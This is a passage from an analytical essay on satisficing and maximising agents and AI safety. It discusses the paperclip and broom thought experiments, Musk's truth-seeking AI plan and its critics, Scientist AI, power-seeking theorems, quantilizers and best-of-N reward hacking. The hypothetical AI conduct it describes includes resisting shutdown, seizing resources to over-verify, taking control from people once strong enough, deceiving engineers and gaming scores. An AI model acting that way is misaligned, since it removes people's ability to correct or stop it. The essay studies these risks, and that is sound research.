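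Both proposals prevent pointless losses by bringing back the comparison of benefits with costs. Weber's rule requires an agent to do at least as much as it would if it maximised the good minus the burden, with the burden multiplied by the ratio. Chappell and Weber are also concerned with when an act is morally wrong, and both allow that an agent may still have most reason to do what is best.

Tucker distinguishes satisficing from maximising by separating reasons that justify a choice from reasons that require it. Someone choosing between 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being has an excellent reason to take the first option, because it provides 9,000,000 units. On the view he sketches, an improvement requires someone to choose the better option only when the alternative isn't good enough. If the alternative is good enough, the improvement justifies choosing the better option but doesn't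 require it.

This answers the charge that the satisficer has no reason for its choice, but it still allows the loss. Chappell's answer forbids the loss but makes the agent a maximiser within limits. Tucker claims only "a kind of stalemate", with no good argument yet for or against strict satisficing. The dispute has little bearing on when to stop gathering evidence, because another search or test nearly always uses time or some other resource.

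### Changing the price of an inspection

Since a fixed satisficer doesn't take costs into account, changing the costs should distinguish it from a maximiser. In the search for a durable part, both start with an aspiration level of 5,000 hours, and the workshop then makes inspections cheaper. The net result is the average value of the chosen part minus the units spent on inspections.

| Price of an inspection | Maximiser's level | Maximiser's net result | Satisficer's level | Satisficer's net result |
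|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 units | 5,000 hours | 50 | 5,000 hours | 50 |
| 4.5 units | 7,000 hours | 70 | 5,000 hours | 66 |
| 2 units | 8,000 hours | 80 | 5,000 hours | 71 |
| 0.5 units | 9,000 hours | 90 | 5,000 hours | 74 |

Raising the stakes has a similar effect. If every hour of life becomes twice as valuable while an inspection still uses 12.5 units, the maximiser's level rises to about 6,460 hours. If an inspection also uses twice as many units, the level returns to 5,000, because it depends only on the ratio between the value of an hour and the units an inspection uses. The satisficer's level stays at 5,000 in both cases.

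The change in price has to be large enough to move the maximiser's stopping point. When the workshop tests for counterfeits, doubling the price from one unit to two doesn't move it, so that change wouldn't distinguish the maximiser from an agent with a fixed 95% threshold.

An adaptive satisficer is harder to distinguish from a maximiser, because its aspiration level could also rise when inspections become cheaper. Simon's agent raises its level when good options are easy to find, and Simon suggested that the cost of getting information might be one measure of this ease. Timing may help to tell the two apart, since a maximiser that learns the new price should change its level before the next inspection, while an agent that adjusts by experience has to search for a while first.

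Someone whose stopping point moves is a maximiser only if it moves in line with the costs and stakes. The New York University students who chose among sums of money changed their stopping point with the number of options, which shouldn't have affected it. They were neither satisficers with one fixed level nor maximisers who had counted the costs correctly.

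## Why a maximising AI system might never stop checking

A maximiser that takes the drawbacks of an inspection into account will eventually stop inspecting. But it counts only the drawbacks that appear in its utility function. If an AI system's utility function includes only paperclips, the system gives no weight to the electricity and land it uses or to other people's plans. It may then over-verify, which means it keeps checking its work long after the checks start doing more harm than good for the people it serves.

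### A million paperclips and a full cauldron

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined an AI, far more capable than people, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He doubted that asking for exactly one million would help, because the AI could never completely rule out that it had hallucinated making the paperclips or that its memories were false. It would therefore probably always expect more utility from carrying on, and from building more equipment, than from stopping.

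*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, tells the story with ten paperclips. It lists the problem as an example of "infrastructure profusion", a failure in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. Another example is a machine that seizes resources to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

Soares (2017) made the same argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, using a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that looks through possible actions, predicts the score each would lead to, and takes one that scores well. The program doesn't have to find the best action, since no real system has time to examine them all.

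1. The goal is bounded. A full cauldron is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so the broom gains nothing by filling a second one.
2. With these utilities, the expected utility of a plan is simply the probability p that the cauldron ends up full, because p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
3. The broom's credence never reaches 1. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.
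4. The broom has resources to spare and can always find some use for them that raises p a little.
5. Stopping is worth p and continuing is worth slightly more, so the broom continues.

The second step turns a modest goal into an endless one. The broom may already have reached the maximum utility, but its expected utility stays below that maximum as long as it has any doubt that the cauldron is full. In Soares's example, the broom is 99.9% sure and still looks for ways to become more certain.

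Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and that each check reveals nine failures out of ten, gives no false alarms, and leaves time to refill the cauldron. One more check then raises the probability of success by 0.0009. If the broom finds nothing wrong, its doubt falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, and the next check adds about a tenth as much. After ten clean checks the doubt is about one in ten trillion, but an eleventh would still raise the probability of success slightly.

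Ten looks through the same sensor wouldn't reduce the doubt that far, because most of the remaining doubt would soon be about the sensor itself, as with the workshop's stuck gauge. To reduce that doubt, the broom would need another kind of sensor, and then some way to check its own memory and reasoning. Bostrom's worries about hallucination and false memory are of this kind. They help explain why the AI in his story ends up taking over resources instead of just recounting its paperclips.

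The broom takes resources only because they raise the probability that it achieves its goal, not out of any desire to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, complains that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That may be fair to some of those stories, but it doesn't apply to the broom.

### Free checks and repairable errors

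One hidden premise is that checking costs the system nothing it values. Let d be the chance that a check reveals a failure if there is one, r the chance that the system can then repair it, and c the utility that the check uses up. Another check is worth making on its own account only if

(1 − p) × d × r > c.

When c is zero, the inequality holds however small the doubt, provided d and r are above zero. When c is above zero, the checking ends quickly. With the figures above (d = 0.9 and r = 1), a broom that loses one millionth of a unit per check stops after three clean checks. If it loses one trillionth, it stops after nine.

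So even a tiny penalty for each check would be enough, as long as the checks are independent and the penalty stays the same. But the penalty has to be part of the system's own utility. A check that takes over a city's power supply does the city great harm, but the penalty c is still zero if the score depends only on the cauldron. Soares points out that Mickey's program leaves out much else that Mickey cares about. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values.

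In principle, maximising would be harmless if the score were complete. A broom that gave the proper weight to everything Mickey cares about would stop at a sensible point. But people set small tasks partly to avoid having to list everything they care about, and a maximiser needs that list even to fill a cauldron.

An agent with a greedier goal would stop investigating sooner. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that wants to consume as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind. Once it expected only tiny improvements, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, because further experiments would use up matter that could be cheesecake. An AI that wants a single cheesecake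 has no other use for the matter, so it lacks this reason to stop. People would be no better off with the greedier agent, since it also uses up the galaxies.

The argument also assumes that the system can still repair an error it finds. If the broom can do nothing more about the cauldron, r is zero, and Good's theorem implies that looking again is worthless.

However, this doesn't necessarily make the system check less. Suppose the broom has one bucket and can pour it only once. It has no reason to look at the cauldron afterwards, but it has good reason to measure the cauldron, the bucket and its own aim beforehand. If those measurements are free and it has no deadline, it may never pour. This is Skyrms's paradox of the agent that always takes free information.

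Checks can also do damage. If each recount of the paperclips has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing one unnoticed, recounting stops being worthwhile once the remaining doubt is about that small. But this limit applies only to that method of checking, and the system could respond by building a gentler counting machine.

### Other goals, deadlines and resistance

Someone who has bought milk doesn't keep checking forever that they bought it, because they have other things to do. An AI with several goals might stop checking for the same reason.

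Whether a maximising system keeps checking depends on its goals. Suppose the broom must also sweep the floor and light the fire. After finishing all three tasks, it can still doubt that it has done each one properly. It will divide its spare resources among the checks, but it will still use them all. To limit the total, the system needs at least one goal that extra checking would damage, such as preserving wildlife. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. Seizing a power station would then lower the probability of success. The commenter argued that an AI able to understand "make 10 paperclips" could understand the rest too. That seems plausible, but the designer must also get the AI to pursue the whole instruction, which understanding alone doesn't guarantee.

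A deadline works differently because the system can't fix errors after it passes. If the task is to make a million paperclips today, by midnight the system has either succeeded or failed, and a recount tomorrow can't change the result. *Superintelligence 12* also suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil as ways to make large investments in infrastructure less attractive.

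Deadlines have two weaknesses. They don't limit what the system does before time runs out, and a very capable system might do a lot in a day. The system can also be unsure that its clock is right. If it assigns a one-in-a-billion chance that midnight hasn't come yet, checking still has some value, though a billion times less than before. If actions carry no penalty, that is enough to keep the system checking. A deadline therefore works best with a small penalty for each action. Without the deadline, that penalty might have to be much larger.

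The wording of the time limit also matters. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow thinks the AI has no reason to acquire power or invent new technology, because either would only delay the milk. This is convincing until the milk is delivered. After that, the AI can't be certain that the delivery succeeded, and "as soon as possible" sets no deadline, so if the first delivery failed, a late one would still be better than none. "As soon as possible" could therefore be a riskier goal than "within the next ten minutes", even though it sounds more urgent.

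How much the risk increases depends on how fast the milk loses its value. Suppose delivering it is worth 1 unit now and half as much after each hour of delay, and the AI sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it failed to deliver the milk. A day later, the AI could gain at most 0.001 × (1/2)²⁴, or about 60 trillionths of a unit, by checking and delivering again. A very small penalty for each action would be enough to stop it from checking. But if lateness hardly matters, the AI has almost as much reason to check tomorrow as today.

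A goal that recurs, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, gives the AI a reason to protect future production. If it took over the planet to recount this year's paperclips, people might resist, or the upheaval might cause some disaster that stopped production next year. After thousands of recounts, the chance of having miscounted would probably be far smaller than the chance of such a setback, so on this argument the AI would not take over.

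That is a good reason not to seize resources for the sake of a recount, especially while the AI is weak enough for people to stop it. But the AI also has a reason to defend that future. Suppose it wants to make its quota for each of the next 100 years, and there is a 1% chance each year that people will shut it down for good. If it leaves them in charge, it can expect about 63 successful years. If it tries to take control and has a 90% chance of succeeding, after which nothing threatens it, it can expect 90. If its chance of succeeding is only 10%, it can expect 10, so it will leave people in charge. The risk of resistance therefore restrains the AI only until it is strong enough to be likely to succeed, and a recurring goal gives it more reason than a one-off goal to become that strong.

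### What a credence threshold changes

A broom with a 95% threshold would have stopped before it reached 99.9%. The threshold removes the last step of the argument, in which the broom compares p with a slightly higher probability and picks the higher one. It then doesn't matter that the broom can't be certain, or that it has water and time left over. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested something similar, with levels between 89% and 95%, but noted that Bostrom had considered such proposals at length and still thought an AI would be extremely difficult to constrain.

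Much of the difficulty arises while a satisficer is still below its threshold. If the cauldron has a slow leak and the broom is stuck at 90%, short of its 95% threshold, the broom has nearly the same reasons as a maximiser to collect more resources. It also has the same reason to avoid being switched off. Soares argues that a capable system will try to prevent a shutdown if it predicts that the shutdown would lower its score, and a broom at 90% would predict this. The threshold also does not rule out drastic ways of reaching 95%, or the possibility that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser.

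The designer must also make the threshold a rule that ends the search, because a maximiser that is rewarded for reaching the threshold may still never stop checking. Suppose the broom gets one point if its credence reaches 95% and none otherwise, and its program maximises expected points. It then has a reason to make as sure as it can that its credence will reach 95% and that nothing will interfere. It even has a reason to tamper with its own beliefs, much as Clifford's shipowner did.

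Even a proper stopping rule covers only the part of the system that follows it. Soares gives the example of a system that has a limited task but whose subprocesses each maximise something of their own, such as the efficient use of memory. The main program might stop working on the cauldron while one of its subprocesses kept maximising.

### A machine that seeks the truth above all

So far, the system has checked the truth about a cauldron only because its goal was to fill the cauldron. In 2023, when Elon Musk announced xAI, the AI company he founded, he proposed making truth the goal. He argued that a "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" AI would favour humanity because a world with humans is much more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

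Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe must avoid delusions, because a rocket built on false physics will blow up, and that it must be curious about everything, including what will become of humanity. In his view, eliminating people would give the AI material for only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, much like those it already had, and it would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

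This argument is stronger than it may look, because it doesn't require the AI to be kind. It requires only that keeping people takes few resources and that nothing can replace them as a source of information. An AI unsure of what it will want to know in a thousand years has a further reason to keep them, since it can study them later but can't undo their extinction. Musk also claims less for the plan than some of his critics suggest. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that trying was better than not trying. He doesn't expect people to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, and he compared their position to that of chimpanzees in protected zones.

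Musk repeated the argument in October 2026, in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, he called the pursuit of truth, combined with curiosity, the most important principle of AI safety. He said a human society spread over several planets would hold far more information than a dead universe. He still thought AI might threaten human survival. He also warned against forcing a model to accept contradictory claims, citing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and in Musk's reading it concludes that it should deliver them dead. That is a reason not to make an AI lie, but an honest AI could still place no value on people.

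In the workshop, an agent that cared only about accuracy kept testing until it ran out of tests. An AI that maximised truth for its own sake would treat every question this way, and no discovery would be enough for it to stop. Musk is betting that such an AI would find people more useful to study than to use as raw material.

### Emptying the solar system

In his reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. In the same way, a curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might finish studying human flourishing and move on to something else. Fortune (2023) made a similar point with a 1967 short story in which a computer keeps five people alive to torture them for entertainment.

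Alexander's most interesting objection concerns the definition of curiosity. Suppose xAI trains an AI that explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons, as a curious AI should. Its actual goal might be to know the nature and position of everything in the solar system. Once it became powerful enough, it might destroy everything there, because an empty solar system is easy to know completely. Or its curiosity might depend on a formal measure of complexity. Random noise is more complex than people by some measures, so the AI might replace people with noise.

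These two examples follow from two natural ways to score a truth-seeker, one of which is by its remaining error. If the AI has 1,000 open yes-or-no questions about the solar system and a credence of 50% in each answer, its total Brier penalty is 250. It could reduce the penalty by doing research, or it could remove everything in the solar system and know that the answer to every question about what is there is "nothing".

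The other way is to score the AI by how much it learns. The usual unit is the bit, the information gained from one toss of a fair coin. If the AI can already predict a person's next choice with 90% confidence, watching the choice gives it only about 0.47 bits on average, so an AI scored this way would choose to watch coin tosses over people who are that predictable.

Musk needs a measure on which people score higher than both emptiness and noise. "Interesting" is probably the right word, but what people find interesting depends on what they care about. They would rather hear what one friend said about another than how many electrons a carbon atom has. Building that preference into an AI looks about as hard as building in a morality, and raises the same question of whose to use.

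Patel granted that people may be more interesting than rocks, but asked Musk whether they are more interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would add little, and that variety matters as well as number. Patel replied that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. It might then keep people as well, but they would have a small place in its plans.

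Alexander also doubts that a curious AI would keep living people. It could scan them, dispose of the originals and run simulations that use fewer resources. But an AI that cared about accuracy could never be sure that its simulations were faithful, so it would have reason to keep some originals to check them against. That supports Musk's position, although the AI might need only a few thousand people and would have no reason to let them live as they pleased.

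In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute an earlier step in the argument, the common assumption that any intelligent mind would enjoy finding things out as people do. They argue that an AI could do the work of curiosity by calculating the value of information. It would investigate strange noises because such investigations have proved useful before, and it would feel no more attached to discovery than a driver is to opening car doors. They accept that training might leave an AI with some liking for discovery itself, but they think the calculation is more likely.

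If they are right, an ordinary AI would study people as the workshop's agent studies a part, until it knew enough for its purposes. It would then stop and have no further reason to keep people around, so Musk's argument doesn't apply to it. He could reply that he is describing an AI that xAI has deliberately trained to value understanding, but he told Patel that he couldn't promise the AI would keep to that mission.

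*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of the supplement, says that no one knows how to do such training. In 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that instructions can produce something quite different from what a company wants, but weak evidence about what a real truth-seeker would do, since Grok plainly wasn't one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

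Musk and his critics disagree about what to compare humanity with. Musk compares it with a few more identical robots, while his critics compare it with the best truth-producing machinery that the same matter and energy could make. The critics' comparison seems right for a maximiser, which by definition chooses the best available use of its resources. But Musk could still be right if people were a unique source of information and needed few resources.

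Patel also distinguished knowing the truth from telling it. An AI that designs a rocket engine has to be right about physics, but it could still deceive the engineers who check the design. Musk said that reality is the best verifier, because no one can fool physics. Patel answered that the AI could fool people about what it had done. Musk then talked about building debuggers that trace a model's mistakes and deceptions to their origin. That would help, but people would no longer be relying on the AI's love of truth to keep them safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, is doubtful about xAI in particular, writing that its former safety team has left and that Musk responded by calling safety everyone's job.

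Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders. If its owner told it to be curious and it began dissecting people, the owner could tell it to stop. An AI with curiosity as its own goal would have no reason to obey.

### Estimating without seeking

An AI could also hold accurate beliefs without any drive to improve them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" that only explains what people have observed and answers questions with probabilities.

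The research organisation LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as resting on intelligence, goals and the actions open to a system, which they call "affordances". They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator judges how probable they are. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments, provided the estimator stays neutral.

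Suppose the workshop asks whether a part is genuine, and two theories about its origin fit the evidence equally well. One implies a 90% chance that it is genuine and the other 30%. An agent that maximised accuracy would look for a test to show which theory was true. The Scientist AI would average the two probabilities and answer 60%. It "rests in that ambiguity", as Fornasiere and colleagues put it, making the best estimate it can from the data it has without looking for more. It also differs from a satisficer, because it has no threshold to reach.

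The training data also separate facts from claims. If a supplier writes that a part is genuine, the data record only that the supplier wrote this, and the estimator has to infer whether it is true. LawZero hopes the system will learn what people say and want without adopting their aims.

A harder problem is that predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a trusted estimator forecasts that a bank will probably fail, so depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the estimator had forecast that the bank was safe, the bank would have survived. Either forecast would have been accurate, so rewarding accuracy in training could teach the estimator to pick whichever one made the future easier to predict. This is a mild form of Alexander's emptied solar system.

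LawZero proposes keeping the effects of an answer out of the training signal, a property it calls consequence invariance. During training, people would ask only conditional questions, such as how likely a bank would be to fail if the estimator put the chance at 10% or 50%. If several answers would prove consistent with the outcome, a rule would choose among them without considering their consequences, for instance by picking the one that commits least about the future. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these conditional questions is still an open problem.

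*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that such a predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. The argument covers goals that might arise inside the predictor, and the paper grants that someone could still use the predictor in an agentic system. Some proposals would use it this way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for any agent, however its developers built it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates what would happen if it did.

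A guardrail could stop some over-verification. If the broom proposed to take over the city's power supply to double-check the cauldron, the predictor could report a high probability of harm, and the surrounding software could block the plan. But people would have to decide what probability of harm is low enough, and whether to gather more evidence before trusting the estimate. Jeffrey's scientist, who reports a probability and accepts no hypothesis, leaves the physician with the same decisions. If the broom used the predictor only to learn how likely the cauldron was to be full, it would get a better-calibrated answer, perhaps 99.97%, but would still fetch more water to raise that probability.

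## AI agents designed to satisfice, and whether they stay limited

A credence threshold determines when an agent may stop, but it doesn't limit what the agent does before then. The simplest satisficing agent is also free to act in extreme ways, because it accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagined a satisficing agent that gets one unit of utility per paperclip and is satisfied with an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no reason to make more, or to keep counting the ones it has. Armstrong still thought people should assume such an agent is as dangerous as a maximiser.

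### Becoming a maximiser or building one

His argument applies to an agent that can rewrite its own program.

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Putting a maximiser in charge therefore gives at least as much expected utility as leaving a satisficer in charge, unless others punish the agent for being a maximiser.
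2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its level, it can also reach the level by becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry on from there.
3. If the original plan is complicated and rewriting the program is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way.

The first two steps show that the rule allows the agent to become a maximiser, but not that the agent would prefer to. The third step is meant to show that preference, but it assumes that the agent favours easy plans, and the rule gives it no reason to.

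In the comments on the essay, one reader asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its level would change. The reply was that becoming a maximiser would reach the level, whereas staying the same might not. This is a reason to change only for an agent below its level, and that agent could make a maximiser's decisions without rewriting itself.

A reader called BruceyB found a case where rewriting does seem necessary. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9 paperclips, plays a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses those, 10. As a satisficer she can't refuse the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, which raises her expected utility to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5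 × 10 = 9 and meets her level.

But Sally could do just as well by deciding to turn down the first offer and changing nothing else about herself. An agent that chose its whole strategy in advance would do this automatically. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would often behave like a maximiser anyway. In this case it would, because only the best strategy reaches the level. If the level were 8.5, taking the first offer would reach it too.

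Some of the disagreement came from different meanings of "satisficer". Armstrong's agent is satisfied once the expected number of paperclips reaches its threshold, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages ten. Several readers had in mind an agent that gets no utility from any paperclip after the ninth. The gamble is worth almost nothing to that agent. It doesn't need to become a maximiser because it already maximises a capped utility, and it has the same reason as the broom to keep checking forever.

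A designer could instead require the agent to keep its expected utility above the level from then on. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the agent could do this by blinding itself, since its expectations can't fall if it receives no new information. In the workshop, an agent that had to keep its credence above 95% would refuse a free test when its credence was 98.5%, because a contrary result would lower it to 94.1%.

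A satisficer that can't edit its own program could still build a maximiser to do the job. One reader considered this the real problem, because the satisficer might stop once it was satisfied while the maximiser kept running unsupervised. A ban on building maximisers would be hard to write, and it would also have to cover machines that are far from being maximisers but still very dangerous, such as a paperclip factory that copies itself.

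### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that satisficers also tend to seek power, in the broad sense of keeping many outcomes available. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) then proved a general result about "retargetable" decision rules, whose choices a designer can redirect by changing the utility function or some other setting. Turner's post about that paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers among the designs covered, along with maximisers and agents that sample a few plans and take the best.

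Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and do one of three jobs. There are 24 ways to assign utilities of 10, 6, 2 and 1 to these four outcomes. A maximiser switches itself off only when doing so has a utility of 10, which happens in 6 of the 24 arrangements, or 25%.

A satisficer also needs a way to choose among the satisfactory outcomes. The table compares a robot that picks one at random with a robot that switches itself off whenever doing so is satisfactory.

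| Outcomes that reach the level | Switches off, if it picks at random | Switches off, if it prefers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 of 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 of 4 | 25% | 100% |

If the robot picks at random, lowering its standards makes no difference on average. Three of the four outcomes require it to stay on, so it stays on three-quarters of the time. Lower standards help only when the robot also prefers to switch off.

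The result depends on counting every arrangement of the utilities equally, but designers don't choose utilities at random. A designer who wanted a robot to switch off could give that outcome a high utility. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines several theorems of this kind, including Turner and Tadepalli's, and argues that the case for a tendency to seek power is too weak to support the claim that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk. Staying switched on in a toy example is a long way from taking power away from people, but the example does undermine the hope that an agent will be safe merely because it accepts a good-enough outcome.

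Armstrong's and Turner's arguments both work because the rule doesn't specify which satisfactory plan to choose. A satisficer treats every plan that meets its level as tied, whereas a maximiser seldom faces an exact tie. Suppose the workshop's tests are free and the agent accepts any plan with an expected loss of no more than 5 units. It could stop testing at a lead of three, or it could seize every gauge in the country and test until the lead reached seven. The rule allows either plan if the agent's utility function gives no weight to other people's gauges.

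### Choosing at random from what people would do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way to fill the gap, a design called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a way of making satisficing precise.

1. Start from a trusted range of actions, each with a probability. The probabilities might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action.
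2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in the trusted range.

With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the top 1%. Discarding the other 99% makes each remaining action up to 100 times as likely as before. In general, if D(a) is the original probability of action a, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that action does, which the utility function may leave out entirely. If no action has negative harm, the expected harm is at most

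Σ [D(a)/q] × h(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a),

or 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted range.

Suppose the workshop's technicians do an average of 0.05 units of unrecorded harm per job. A 0.01-quantilizer that starts from their behaviour does at most 5 units on average, and it does that much only if all the harm comes from the top-scoring 1% of actions. If harm is unrelated to the score, the agent averages 0.05 units, like the technicians. If a technician would take over the city's power supply in one job out of a billion, the agent would do so in at most one out of ten million, whereas a maximiser would do so every time if that action scored highest.

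MIRI argues that quantilizing also answers the worry that an agent might build a maximiser. Building one may be an excellent way to reach a level of utility, but a quantilizer will hardly ever do it if people hardly ever would. The same limit applies to brilliant plans. If technicians would come up with a much better way to test parts once in a million jobs, the 0.01-quantilizer will use it at most once in 10,000.

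Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more expected utility under the same kind of guarantee. As *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* explains, if all you know about the hidden harm is that the trusted behaviour does little of it on average, you can't do better than to quantilize.

### Where the ceiling gives way

Whether a quantilizer stays limited depends on its trusted range. If the range gives every possible plan equal probability, it doesn't favour what people would do, and Turner lists quantilizers of this kind among the designs that tend to seek power. The protection comes from the human behaviour in the range, and picking at random from the top plans adds little without it.

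The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the score are harmful or neutral. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens if they can also be good. If the missing effects can be worth up to c units, and cost the technicians' jobs no more than k units on average, then the quantilizer's missing effects are worth at least

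−k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.05, q = 0.01 and c = 0, this gives the same loss of 5 units as before, but raising c to 1 increases the loss to 104. When c is 1, the technicians' average of 0.05 might combine frequent small benefits with rare disasters, and the top 1% might contain all the disasters. Carey also showed that when the missing effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

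Quantilizing also limits risk less well when an agent makes repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and a technician would take each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, and so all three once in a billion jobs. An agent that quantilizes each step separately, with q = 0.01, could take each with a probability of 1 in 10 and all three once in 1,000 jobs, a million times as often as the technician. If the agent instead ranked whole plans and picked from the top 1%, it would take all three steps at most 100 times as often as the technician. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ranking them all soon becomes impossible.

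A quantilizer that is scored on accuracy alone and chooses a whole investigation at once will be about as thorough as the most thorough people it imitates. Suppose one technician in 100 runs eleven or more tests on a doubtful part. A 0.01-quantilizer that imitates technicians will run at least eleven tests, but it won't run a million if no technician ever would.

Now suppose the agent quantilizes each decision about whether to continue, and a technician always has a 10% chance of running one more test. Another test always scores higher than stopping, so it makes up the top 10% of the technician's choices. The agent picks from the top 1%, so it always runs another test and never stops. A technician would run ten more in a row about once in ten billion jobs.

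### Quantilizers in games and robots

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. People played the games to supply the trusted range of actions, and a neural network learned to imitate their best-scoring rounds.

| Game | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted | Rounds played by people | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
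|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Much better with q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three games. In Hopper, the agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, although the theory gave them a guarantee only in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the networks only approximate a true quantilizer and learn from a sample of human play, so the guarantee may not carry over. With five runs per method, the results are suggestive at best.

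Developers of language models use a method closely related to quantilizing, called best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers, a second program scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return an answer only if the model writes it, so with N = 100 it returns any given answer at most 100 times as often as the model alone would, which is the same limit that a 0.01-quantilizer has.

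Harder selection can still do harm when there is a ceiling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, for a broad class of such methods, the true quality of the answers rises and then falls as the system selects harder on an imperfect score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern as N increased, and proposed making the scores more pessimistic.

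Favouring high-scoring options without always taking the top one can help a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. The system picked at random from 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Most of that gain was lost when the preference for higher scores was very weak, because the system then ignored useful information in the scores. No single setting was best on every measure.

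### Passing a target from step to step

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives an agent a target with both an upper and a lower limit. In the simplest version, described in *Aspiration-based designs 2*, the agent makes the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to ranges and to several quantities at once.

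Suppose the workshop wants between 9 and 11 spare parts by tomorrow evening, and the agent can order up to 10 today and up to 10 tomorrow. The agent first works out that it can reach any total from 0 to 20, so the target is feasible. It then chooses today's order more or less freely.

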